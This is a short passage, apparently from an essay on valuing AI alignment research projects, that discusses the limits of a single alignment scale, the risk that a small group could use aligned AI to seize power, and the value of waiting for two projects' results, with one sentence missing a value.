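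The single scale can also underrate a project. For example, a project that only taught an AI to leave people alone could be worth s even if it brought the AI almost no closer to full alignment.

A single number also doesn't show whose goals the AI shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. In that case, aligning the AI better with the group could make the future worse for everyone else. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even aligning AI with society's present values could make their flaws permanent.

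Another limitation of the example is that the funder must choose one project, when a delay might allow both. If developers waited for both to finish, they could use the long shot's result if it succeeded and the steady project's otherwise. On the curve with a ledge, this is worth 0.10 + 0.9s, more than either project alone for any s between 0 and 1. On the straight line it is worth 0.545, and on the step curve 0.10. Waiting for both is never worse than choosing the better of the two, as long as nobody else builds a dangerous AI in the meantime and the steady project's result doesn't fall in a dip in the payoff curve.
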